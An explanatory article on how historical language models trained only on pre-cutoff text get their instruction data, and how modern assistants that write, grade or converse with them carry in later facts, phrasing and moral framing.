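# Modern chatbot-written instruction data in historical language models

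## What is a historical language model, and why does it need instruction data?

A historical language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date, such as 1900, 1913 or 1931. Some researchers call it a "vintage language model" or "history LM". The best-known examples appeared in 2025 and 2026 and range from one-person hobby projects to the work of university groups. To make such a model conversational, its builders need example conversations. They have usually had a modern assistant, meaning a present-day chat model such as Claude or GPT, write, rephrase, select or grade these examples. This can introduce present-day wording, moral assumptions and later facts into a model that is useful only if it lacks them.

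Historical language models interest researchers because they lack knowledge of what came after their training text. The economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that a model trained on modern text retains its knowledge of how events turned out, whatever instructions a user gives it. They compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. Varnum and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, likewise distinguish a historical model, whose ignorance comes from its training, from a modern model that plays a role when told to speak as a Victorian. The computer scientists Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, want to test whether a model can arrive at inventions that postdate its training text, or learn a programming language from a few examples when nothing in that text mentions a digital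 computer.

### Pretraining and the cutoff

Pretraining is the first and much the largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the true next token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

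$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came. Nobody marks any sentence as a fact or as an opinion. Spelling, the price of bread and views on the proper place of women all enter in the same way, as regularities in which token follows which.

The cutoff is the latest date that text in the training data should come from. Builders choose it for historical or practical reasons. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) chose the last year before the First World War for their model, TypewriterLM. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 for talkie because United States copyright has expired on works up to that point.

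Even the list of tokens can be modern. Luo and colleagues built theirs from the old corpus to keep later vocabulary out. *presci-6L256d*, a very small model with a 1543 cutoff, instead uses the token list of GPT-2, a 2019 model of web text. That list suits modern spelling better, so it splits an Old English word into 3.88 tokens on average, compared with 1.37 for a word of modernised prose.

The table lists the six models that matter most for instruction data. Most of the figures come from Luo and colleagues. *TimeCapsuleLLM 1800-1875 London* (haykgrigorian) describes the first model, *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run* (Willison, 2026) identifies the second model's corpus, and *Pre-1900 Corpus* documents the GPT-1900 corpus.

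| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM (version 2) | 1.2 billion | 1875 | London texts, 1800–1875 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 28,035 British Library books, 1837–1899; 2.93 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | before 1900 | English-language texts, including American newspapers |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens of historical books and newspapers |
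| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913; almost 98% from Harvard Library books |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, journals, patents and case law |

All of these are small by current standards, and the supply of old text is limited. Willison, a software developer, tested Mr. Chatterbox and found that it rarely gave a useful answer. Using a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, Willison estimated that the model needed about 7 billion tokens, more than twice what it was trained on. By the same rule, talkie has exactly enough. Luo and colleagues trained on their corpus about 2.6 times over to reach 140 billion tokens.

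Finance researchers build models of the same type with recent yearly cutoffs, so that a model cannot score well on a test of market forecasts by remembering what prices did next. Examples include ChronoGPT, the subject of *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), and DatedGPT, which includes the 1.3-billion-parameter *DatedGPT-2019-Instruct*.

### From continuing to answering

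Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* gives an example from TimeCapsuleLLM. Given the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", the model went on to describe London streets "filled with protest and petition" and the policies of Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary. That is a good continuation, but the same behavior causes trouble when a user types a question. In a nineteenth-century book, a question is often followed by a second question or by the rest of the essay it opened, and a base model that has learned its corpus well will continue a user's question the same way. It is also unlikely to stop soon, since books run for hundreds of pages.

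*Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*, a student replication of Mr. Chatterbox, roughly measured the effect of instruction data. The base model gave a responsive reply to 12% of 25 test prompts and never ended a reply on its own. After training on single question-and-answer exchanges, 56% of replies were responsive and 96% ended on their own. A further version, trained on a cleaned mixture of conversations, raised these figures to 76% and 100%. A language model did the scoring, and with only 25 prompts, one reply changes a result by four percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. The increase in replies that ended is too large to be noise, but it holds only for short prompts. Given much longer input, the final model kept generating text until it hit its length limit.

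Fine-tuning produced this change. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on a far smaller set of instruction-response pairs. For example, a pair might consist of the instruction "How does one decline an invitation to dinner?" and the response "Write the same day, express regret, and give the reason in a few words." After training on enough pairs, the model's most likely continuation of a request is an answer, followed by a marker that ends the reply. Since the model learns to reproduce the responses token by token, it also learns their length, tone and manners.

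Many builders add preference training, in which the model writes several answers to the same request and a judge compares or scores them. For the request "How may ink be taken out of linen?", one answer might name a remedy while another digresses into the history of flax. The judge prefers the first, and training makes answers like it more probable relative to answers like the second. The judge can be a person, but for talkie it was a modern assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even if the judge writes none of the training text, its preferences determine which of the model's habits are strengthened.

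Instruction data also affects how much of the knowledge in the old corpus a user can get from the model. Luo and colleagues gave several models descriptions of historical events and asked them to explain each event and give its year. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and added something true that was not in the question. On events before its cutoff, talkie's base model answered correctly 2.9% of the time and the conversational version 34.5%. TypewriterLM's score rose from 0.9% to 6.2% with the larger of its two instruction sets.

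The natural explanation is that the base models had already learned about these events but could not produce them on request. The tuning may also have taught them some of the facts, since talkie's first instruction pairs came partly from encyclopedias. Either could produce a gain on events before the cutoff, so the gain alone can't distinguish between them.

### Why old text yields few pairs

A company that builds a modern chat model can pay people to write instruction-response pairs or have an existing model generate them. Luo and colleagues rule out both methods for a historical model because either would introduce information and perspectives that the cutoff was meant to exclude. Ready-made modern datasets have the same problem. Levine and colleagues expected them to "bake in anachronistic knowledge, style, and expectations" about how a chat assistant should behave.

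That leaves the old text itself, and little of it resembles a conversation between someone who asks and someone who helps. TypewriterLM's corpus includes a collection of English dialogues, but it supplies only 0.67 million of the 54 billion tokens, or about one in 80,000. Novels contain much more dialogue, but it is mixed with narration and depends on the plot. Parliamentary debates and trials at London's Old Bailey record real speech and together make up a little over 0.4% of the tokens. However, political debate and courtroom questioning are poor examples of how to help someone with a request, such as explaining a recipe. Most everyday conversation before sound recording was never transcribed.

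According to Willison, Trip Venturella, who built Mr. Chatterbox, began with plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw. The plays are almost pure dialogue, but Venturella found that they did not provide enough pairs, and a model with an 1899 cutoff can use only Shaw's early ones. They are probably also a poor fit because a line in a comedy answers another character and seldom gives a stranger what they asked for. Venturella next extracted exchanges from the books in the training corpus, with poor results, and finally had two modern assistants generate the conversations.

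Michael Hla, who built GPT-1900, had the same problem. He tried to extract pairs from the corpus and to rearrange its text into pairs, but neither method worked.

Extracting conversations from old books is difficult partly because optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, garbles the speakers' names and quotation marks that an extraction program would look for. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model pretrained on conventional OCR text reached 30% of the performance of one pretrained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple automatic cleaning. Converting narrative into dialogue also introduces errors. In the student replication, third-person narration had become first-person speech by an invented speaker in roughly 3% of the source pairs.

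Reference books are the best natural source of request-and-response pairs. In a cookbook, the name of the dish can serve as the request and the recipe as the response. Etiquette manuals, dictionaries and letter-writing guides have a similarly regular layout. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first pairs from such works. They then needed other material to teach it to summarise a document or hold a conversation over several turns, because reference books don't demonstrate these tasks.

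### Two routes for modern material

Later material can therefore enter a historical model during pretraining, through the corpus of old text, and during tuning, through the instruction pairs or the judge.

Most pretraining leaks come from dating errors. A catalogue may give the wrong year, or an old book may survive only in an edition with a modern introduction and footnotes. Less obviously, Luo and colleagues found that library records often date a periodical by its first issue, so a series that began in 1882 passes a 1913 filter along with its volumes from after the First World War. This is probably how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia reached TypewriterLM. In *History LLMs* (2025), a forum thread that iamwil opened, Göttlich said that the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones. The description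 of GPT-1900's corpus states that every document predates 1900, but the model card for a stricter variant, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data".

Leaks are classified by the training stage where they enter, regardless of the tool that caused them. Levine and colleagues avoided OCR systems built on modern AI models because those systems sometimes hallucinated present-day facts while transcribing old pages. A hallucinated fact in the pretraining text would be a pretraining leak, even though a modern model wrote it.

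Instruction tuning can introduce modern text into a historical language model even when the pretraining corpus contains none. In *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, Venturella describes the model as "not a modern AI putting on an accent", with a vocabulary and worldview drawn from nineteenth-century literature. That may be accurate for the pretraining text, but Willison objected that tuning on conversations generated by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini weakens the claim that the training used nothing from after 1899.

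The ChronoGPT work puts the separation into mathematics. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* defines two sets for a cutoff τ: pretraining texts dated no later than τ, and instruction texts dated no later than τ. For any text r in the evaluation, t_r is 1 if r belongs to the set in question and 0 if it does not. With D standing for the evaluation data, leakage vanishes only if, for every r,

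$$\frac{q_{T|D}(t_r^{\text{pre}})}{q_T(t_r^{\text{pre}})} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{q_{T|D}(t_r^{\text{ift}})}{q_T(t_r^{\text{ift}})} = 1$$

where "pre" marks pretraining and "ift" instruction fine-tuning. A ratio of 1 means that the choice of evaluation data carries no information about whether the model trained on r. The conditions are separate, so careful dating of the corpus does nothing to satisfy the second. Read literally, the definition also settles the status of imitation: an answer that Claude composes in 2026 in the style of 1890 is a text of 2026.

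Researchers can seldom tell where a wrong answer came from. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaked facts to particular volumes, but they have not found the source of its answer about the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919. A fact like that at least has a date, so researchers can search the corpus and the instruction set for it. Moral framing, meaning the judgments and cautions in an answer, is harder to trace because it usually has no date or phrase to search for. An instruction set could meet both of the ChronoGPT conditions and still teach a model to hedge like a present-day assistant. Luo and colleagues concede that their tests may miss social values from after 1913, because finding them requires prompting for particular responses and judging each one.

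## At which points does a modern assistant enter the data?

A modern assistant can write a whole training conversation, supply part of one, or only choose among answers that another model wrote. How directly it shapes the historical model depends on how fine-tuning uses each half of a pair. In the usual arrangement, the model reads the instruction but learns to reproduce only the response. For an instruction x and a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, training lowers

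$$-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token of the response is a target in this sum, while the instruction is only context for the prediction. An assistant that writes the response therefore supplies the exact words that the historical model learns to produce. An assistant that writes only the instruction influences which requests the model learns to answer. A judge chooses which answers the model learns from, without supplying any of the words.

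From the most direct to the least, the assistant may:

1. write both the instruction and the response, with no old text to work from;
2. write both from an excerpt of an old text;
3. rephrase or clean an old passage, which then serves as the response;
4. write only the instruction, and leave an old passage unchanged as the response;
5. play the user in a conversation of several turns with the historical model;
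6. select which finished examples go into the training set;
7. grade the historical model's answers during preference training.

### Conversations that the assistant writes whole

Mr. Chatterbox is the clearest case. After plays and extracted dialogue failed, Venturella had Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini generate the conversation pairs. Willison reports that this worked, and his summary does not mention basing the pairs on old passages. The model therefore learned to converse largely from text written by two modern assistants. In an exchange Willison published, a user asks how to behave at dinner and the reply opens with "My good fellow". The phrase appears in Victorian novels, but a modern assistant told to sound like a Victorian gentleman would also produce it, so readers cannot tell from the reply alone where the model learned it.

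Asking an assistant to write in the manner of an earlier period works poorly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting alone gave convincing results in preliminary experiments with the best models of the time. Fine-tuning a commercial model on roughly 200 passages from the period, at a cost of $29.50, brought its style close to the originals. Tuning an assistant this way before it writes any pairs would probably improve the wording, but the assistant would retain its knowledge of the following century.

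*Time Machine Experiments* notes that prompting does not reliably suppress a modern assistant's knowledge of later events, especially when that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. For example, an assistant asked to answer as a banker of 1890 which new industries deserve investment might favour motor cars over canals without mentioning anything that happened after 1890. Every statement in the answer could pass a check for dates, but the question and answer would still teach hindsight to a model trained on them.

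The student replication of Mr. Chatterbox used conversations from Claude Haiku that were supposed to keep to nineteenth-century vocabulary and tone. Hand scoring found that 11.7% of the training data drifted from that style. The version the students released drifted in two of its 25 test replies (8%).

The students also tried a second stage of "behavioural" tuning. *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)* reports that responsive replies rose from 76% to 84%, while replies in the period register fell from 92% to 16%, and the rest read like a modern assistant. The conversations were only part of the cause. When the students corrected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, 96% of replies were in register, but only 64% were responsive. They released the model from before this stage because register was the purpose of the project.

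A language model did this scoring too, but the fall from 23 replies in register to four is far too large to be explained by the small number of prompts. The test scored style and responsiveness, but not later facts or moral framing. The released model's answers about its identity hint at something other than style. Asked three times, it described itself once as having no body, once as a correspondent by post, and once as a man of business with a wife. The claim to have no body resembles a chat assistant's usual description of itself and may come from Claude Haiku, though it could also come from a ghost story.

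### Conversations that the assistant writes from old excerpts

Hla used a more constrained method for GPT-1900. A modern model wrote about 53,000 instruction-response pairs from excerpts of the pre-1900 corpus, about 30 million tokens in all. The pairs average about 570 tokens, or a little over 400 words, so the typical response probably runs to several paragraphs.

An excerpt gives the assistant a subject and period facts. If the passage explains how to prevent scale in a steam boiler, the pair will probably be about boilers too. Working from an excerpt should lead to fewer factual errors than writing from memory, but the assistant still writes every sentence that the historical model learns to reproduce.

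The assistant also makes choices that the excerpt does not settle. For example, a nineteenth-century passage might recommend laudanum, a tincture of opium, for a restless infant. The assistant could write an answer that simply gives the dose, add a warning to it, or skip the laudanum and ask about a harmless remedy on the same page. None of the three resulting pairs would contain facts from after 1900, but they would teach very different attitudes to medicine and risk. Hla filtered the pairs afterwards, but a filter can find a telephone number or a mention of penicillin far more easily than a missing recommendation.

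### Old answers, cleaned or given new questions

Some builders take the response from an old book instead of having an assistant compose it, but the text often needs repair first. Levine and colleagues show a machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "emerald green" has become "e^merald ^reen". Anyone can correct that without adding anything. Elsewhere on the same page, whole words are missing, and a person or model cleaning the passage would have to guess them. A modern assistant would guess mostly from modern text.

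An assistant that tidies an answer could also insert present-day facts, as happened with the modern transcription systems that the talkie team rejected. Builders can easily overlook this because the cleaned passage comes from an old book, and they may still call it old text.

Levine and colleagues took talkie's first training pairs from reference books and put them into a simple chat format, but they do not say whether an ordinary program or a modern model made the pairs. A program could convert a cookbook, but an encyclopedia article on glaciers would need at least a template such as "Tell me about glaciers", and a person or model would have to write a more natural question.

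An assistant that writes only the question has less influence. Luo and colleagues used Claude Opus to write the questions for one of TypewriterLM's instruction sets, with old text as the responses and a modern judge to select the pairs. For another set, they had the historical model itself write the questions. The historical model usually does not learn to reproduce the question, but whoever writes it decides what the passage should answer. An 1880 account of factory work could answer "How is cotton spun?" or "What dangers did the children face?", and the second question focuses on a concern that the passage may mention only in passing.

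### How a modern judge trained talkie

Levine and colleagues generated synthetic prompts to make talkie follow a wider range of instructions than reference books demonstrate. They do not name the model or program that wrote the prompts. Talkie then answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers.

The training method was online direct preference optimization, or DPO. "Online" means that the answers come from the model as it currently stands, so that the judge sees new ones as the model changes. For each prompt x, the method needs a preferred answer, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. In its standard form it lowers

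$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The judge affects the formula only by deciding which answer is y_w and which is y_l.

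Each such choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas a single sentence written by an assistant can carry a complete historical fact. Claude Sonnet's choices could not introduce an event that talkie never mentioned, but they could reinforce later facts that talkie had already learned. The 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany because its corpus accidentally included later text. If two answers differed on such a detail, a judge trained on later history might prefer the one with the leaked fact. Levine and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

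Moral framing could pass through the judge more easily. For example, a father might ask talkie how to correct a disobedient son, and talkie might give two answers, one recommending the cane and the other patience and a quiet talk. Both are plausible answers for 1930, and both follow the instruction. If the judge regularly prefers the gentler one, talkie will come to give gentler advice than its corpus would suggest, even though it writes every word itself.

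The best direct evidence of a judge's influence concerns format. According to Levine and colleagues, an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie "emerged from RL speaking in listicles". RL is reinforcement learning, the stage with the judge, and a listicle is an article written as a list, a format common on the web and in chatbot answers. Old manuals contain numbered rules, so the model probably had some tendency to write lists before RL. If the judge repeatedly preferred lists, the model could then have learned to write them much more often. The team mentions the listicles in one parenthetical sentence and gives no count of lists before and after RL, so the size of the effect is unknown.

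In talkie's reported results, Claude Sonnet's average rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. Because Claude Sonnet also supplied the preferences used in training, part of the rise may reflect talkie's adjustment to that particular judge. The ratings measured instruction-following, so a reply that no one in 1930 would have written could still score 5.

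### Chats with Claude Opus

After the preference training, Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie once more, on multi-turn conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, to remove what they call "persistent rough edges" in its conversation. They used rejection sampling, which means generating extra examples and training only on those that pass some test. They do not say what the test was or whether a person or a model applied it.

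Claude presumably played the user. If only talkie's turns were training targets, the model learned from a selection of its own words. If both sides' turns were targets, it also learned to reproduce Claude's words. Levine and colleagues do not specify which turns they used as targets, and the choice greatly affects how much modern text talkie was trained to reproduce.

Even if only talkie's turns were used, Claude's side of the conversation would influence them. Language models continue in the style of the text before them, so a partner who writes like a modern chatbot user is likely to draw out more modern replies than one who writes like a correspondent of 1930. Claude also chose what to ask next. If it politely asked for clarification whenever talkie rambled, talkie learned how to behave toward a patient questioner with modern expectations. Rejection sampling would strengthen this effect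 if chats that went smoothly by present-day standards were more likely to pass the test.

None of this seems to have taught talkie much about computers. When Willison asked it to generate an SVG, a web image format, of a pelican riding a bicycle, talkie replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and described how the bird sat on the saddle. It had evidently learned to answer a request promptly and in full sentences without learning what an SVG was. One prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates how tuning can change the way a model answers without filling a gap in its knowledge.

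Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their historical base models as judges, in what they call a "fully bootstrapped era-appropriate" pipeline. Their account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, lists no model trained this way. The listed releases include the base model, the conversational version and a comparison model of the same design. The note on the conversational version still describes preference training with a language model as the judge.

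Using a historical model as the judge would remove one source of modern preferences, but someone in the present would still decide what it should reward. "Follows the user's instructions" is itself a standard for chat assistants, and a model trained on etiquette manuals might judge replies by a different standard. A judge must also be able to recognise a good answer, and today's historical base models are poor at following instructions of any kind. The team expects to need larger models before this would work.

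### What Ranke-4B's "uncontaminated bootstrapping" involves

Göttlich and colleagues describe their aim for Ranke-4B as "minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining", and call the approach "uncontaminated bootstrapping". The aim concerns values, or judgments about what is right or proper, which are harder to check than dates and events.

When readers discussed the project on the forum Hacker News, one asked how the team had tuned the model for chat. Another linked to the team's notes and summed up the answer as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". This second-hand summary by an anonymous reader suggests that a modern assistant took part, but does not specify whether GPT-5 wrote questions, wrote answers, edited old text or graded the results. As the formulas above show, these uses would have very different consequences.

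Readers in the same discussion disagreed about the model's sample answers. One, who had taught nineteenth-century history, thought they "definitely sound like a Victorian-era writer". Another found them "tame" next to common opinions of the period. Both could be right, since an answer can have old-fashioned sentences but softened opinions. The softening might come from GPT-5 or from the corpus, because people often expressed themselves more carefully in print than in conversation. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from a few samples that the team chose to display.

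### Who wrote what

The table lists the author of each part of the data. "Unspecified" means that the builders' descriptions, or the summaries of them discussed above, don't identify the author.

| Model and stage | Who wrote the question | Who wrote the answer | Who or what selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Unspecified |
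| Student replication of Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku | Claude Haiku | Unspecified |
| GPT-1900, instruction stage | A modern model, from old excerpts | The same modern model | Hla's filtering |
| TypewriterLM, set with Claude's questions | Claude Opus | Authors of the old texts | A modern judge |
| talkie, reference-book pairs | Unspecified | Authors of the reference books | Unspecified |
| talkie, preference training | Unspecified; synthetic prompts | talkie | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
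| talkie, final chats | Claude Opus 4.6, presumably as the user | talkie | Rejection sampling; test unspecified |
| Ranke-4B | Unspecified; GPT-5 reportedly involved | Unspecified; GPT-5 reportedly involved | Unspecified |

For talkie, modern assistants mostly wrote prompts and judged answers, while for Mr. Chatterbox and GPT-1900 they wrote the answers themselves. Talkie's data should therefore be less likely to introduce facts from after the cutoff. It may still introduce modern moral framing, because a judge can change the framing just by selecting some answers over others.

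### The dispute over purity

Builders have described their models as free of modern material, which is hard to reconcile with these methods. In the model card for Mr. Chatterbox, quoted by Willison, Venturella promised "absolutely no training inputs from after 1899". Belshaw's *A Victorian-era LLM* quotes another description, which says the model's vocabulary, ideas and worldview "are formed exclusively from nineteenth-century literature". Neither passage mentions the conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which Venturella disclosed in a separate, more detailed account of the project.

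Willison's word "dilutes" is a mild description of what the synthetic pairs do to the model card's claim. The claim may well be true of the pretraining corpus, but instruction pairs are also training inputs, and assistants of the 2020s wrote these. The objection holds even if nobody finds a modern fact in the model's replies. Whether the pairs also changed the model's worldview is a separate question, and answering it would require comparing the model's opinions before and after tuning.

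The talkie team is more open about the problem, though not entirely consistent. Levine and colleagues first say they built the conversational model "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data", but later in the same report they describe a final round of training on chats with Claude Opus. The first statement is defensible if it means only ready-made datasets, but a 2026 chat with Claude is a modern chat transcript in the ordinary sense. The short note on Hugging Face omits this round, so a researcher who read only that note would know about the judge but not the chats.

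Talkie's developers write that they tried to keep the model free from modern influence, but that reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and they give listicles as an example.

Willison reached a similar verdict on talkie by a different standard. He calls models "vegan" if they are trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright data. In his view, talkie's base model qualifies, but the chat version "isn't entirely pure" because other models helped to tune it. His standard concerns the right to use the text, whereas historians care about its date. Conversations that paid volunteers wrote and licensed last year would meet his standard but be useless as evidence about 1930.

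Ranke-4B's developers make the strongest claim but have published the least detail. In their article on history LLMs, Göttlich and colleagues say that they pretrain and fine-tune "exclusively on texts available prior to specific historical cutoff dates". That cannot be literally true if GPT-5 wrote any of the instruction data. It could still be true if GPT-5 only chose among old passages, though the selection would then be modern. They promised that the project's public repository would soon describe the full training pipeline, and that description would have to establish whether GPT-5 wrote any of the data or only selected it.

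*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* assumes that "some compromise" is involved, whether researchers tune a historical model to converse or teach a modern one to imitate the past. Researchers can avoid the compromise for some purposes by using a base model, but such a model often fails to answer. Luo and colleagues tested separate base and conversational versions of talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, but only one version of Mr. Chatterbox.

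## What do assistant-written pairs carry besides answers?

A training pair written by a modern assistant may contain five kinds of modern content besides the answer: words and meanings newer than the cutoff, sentence habits, moral framing, the role of a helpful assistant, and facts from after the cutoff.

### Five kinds of modern content

New words are the easiest to spot. The verb "prioritize" dates from the mid-twentieth century, so an answer that tells a housekeeper to prioritize her accounts cannot have come from 1900. New senses of old words are harder to spot. In 1900 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and "broadcast" meant to scatter seed by hand.

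A phrase can also be newer than the words in it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the years 1831 to 1930, compares two explanations of why blood flows. A medical textbook of 1888 calls the stroke of the ventricle the "real cause", while a modern model called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the phrase is rare before 1960. "Real cause" implies a single cause, while "primary driver" leaves room for others, so a model that learns the newer phrase may also learn a newer way of explaining things.

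Assistant-written pairs also carry sentence habits, including hedges, balanced summaries and lists. An early version of talkie, for example, wrote listicles. For one question in *Chronologic*, GPT-4o had to write as a United States Army engineer of 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. It concluded that "each type serves distinct roles". The engineer had written, more pointedly, that the rifled gun would be most useful for setting fire to wooden ships at long range.

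Moral framing is easiest to see where old and new opinions are far apart. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) quotes talkie's output that a woman is "inferior to a man intellectually" and that black professors should teach only black pupils. A modern assistant writing pairs on these subjects would probably refuse, soften the opinion or add a caution. Models can also exaggerate the difference. Underwood and colleagues read recent models' answers and report that the models tend to caricature the ways in which old prose departs from present-day norms, for example by making female characters exaggeratedly pious.

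Some critics want builders to add modern moral framing on purpose. Polay and colleagues argue that talkie should have had guardrails, meaning training that discourages harmful replies. Talkie's builders described this as putting "their thumb on the scale", and the critics answered that the corpus was already biased because its authors were largely white, male and elite. That is a fair point about the corpus, but guardrails in the instruction data would make talkie's replies poorer evidence of what the corpus contains. After the release, the builders added a separate model that hides flagged messages behind a button. It warns users without changing what talkie has learned.

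The helpful assistant's role shows in how its answers treat the person asking: it is patient, has no concerns of its own and never treats a question as rude. The historian Benjamin Breen, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), writes that a modern model told to act like Abraham Lincoln remains a chatbot "underneath the top hat".

Instruction pairs drawn from old books can also teach a model a role. Breen traces talkie's manner to the etiquette and letter-writing manuals used for its first instruction pairs, and places the chat version closer to a late Victorian parlour than to the 1920s. Asked what year it was, 100 copies of talkie gave a median answer of around 1860. The manuals may partly explain this, since one dates from 1859, but the corpus also contains a lot of nineteenth-century text.

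Attempts to avoid facts from after the cutoff sometimes introduce them. When *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* tested modern models writing as if in 1914, as many as 20% of the outputs contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that *x*". A model trained on that sentence would learn about *x*. An answer can also show hindsight without stating a specific later fact. In GPT-4o's answer about the guns, both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which implies that rifled guns would win.

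A question may contain a later fact even if its answer does not. *Chronologic* includes a trap question that asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, based on a 1924 radio handbook. Such antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information". If an assistant wrote this question for a training set, the antenna would enter the training data whatever the answer said.

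Hindsight also affects which questions seem worth asking. Few scientists noticed Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas between their publication in 1866 and their rediscovery in 1900. A question about them contains no fact from after 1899, but an assistant would include it mainly because of what happened later. Luo and colleagues describe a similar effect in their test of historical events. They kept only the 1,744 of 2,148 questions that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model, could answer, and they acknowledge that this favours events the model can answer questions about. Choosing training questions this way would introduce the same preference.

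### A worked example

The following answer is an invention for illustration and comes from no dataset. Suppose that an assistant is writing training data for a model with a 1900 cutoff. The instruction is "Should women take employment outside the home?" and the response is:

> This is a question upon which thoughtful people differ. Many women find independence and purpose in paid employment, while others prefer the duties of home, and each choice deserves respect. An employer should judge a woman by her ability, and pay her the same wages as a man for the same work. Husband and wife may share the care of the children between them. In the end, the decision belongs to the woman herself. If you will tell me more of your own situation, I shall gladly advise you further.

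Every word was in common use by 1900, and the answer mentions no later event. The table marks what is modern in it.

| Part of the pair | What is modern | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "outside the home", in the question | Domestic service was the largest occupation for women in Britain, and servants worked inside other people's homes | Hindsight in the question |
| "thoughtful people differ" | The answer opens by declining to take a side | Sentence habit |
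| "Many women … while others …" | It gives both options equal space and equal approval | Sentence habit |
| "each choice deserves respect" | It treats paid work as a preference, although many women worked because they needed the money | Moral framing |
| "share the care of the children" | It presents as ordinary an arrangement that few advice books of the time would have assumed | Moral framing |
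| "the decision belongs to the woman herself" | It gives a husband or father no say | Moral framing |
| "your own situation" | It means circumstances, but in talk about work a reader of 1900 might have understood a post or job | Word sense |
| "I shall gladly advise you further" | The speaker has unlimited time for a stranger | Assistant role |

The table omits the sentence on equal wages because Britain's Trades Union Congress had voted for that principle in 1888. Other opinions in the answer also had supporters. John Stuart Mill argued in 1869 for opening all occupations to women, though he thought that a woman who married generally chose the household as her first duty. Someone in 1900 could have held every view in the response, but the response is modern in how easily it presents them together as common ground.

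For this reason, a reader who sees only this pair cannot prove that it is wrong for its period. It might pass as the opinion of an unusually progressive writer. But if most of the pairs about women in a dataset had the same framing, the model would learn a minority view as the normal answer, even if the pairs used old vocabulary.

### How assistant prose differs from human prose

Researchers have measured sentence habits far better than moral framing. The most detailed study is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They took two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six categories, including fiction, news and academic writing. They gave the first piece to six language models and asked each for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction.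 After removing texts for which any model refused or gave an unusable reply, they had 8,290 left, and they compared the models' writing with the second human piece on 66 features of grammar and rhetoric.

The table gives four of the differences for GPT-4o. Cohen's *d* is an average difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much texts vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as a large effect.

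| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human text | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Leaning on his stick*, he rose" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he came* is certain" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development" for "develop" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "pens and paper" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

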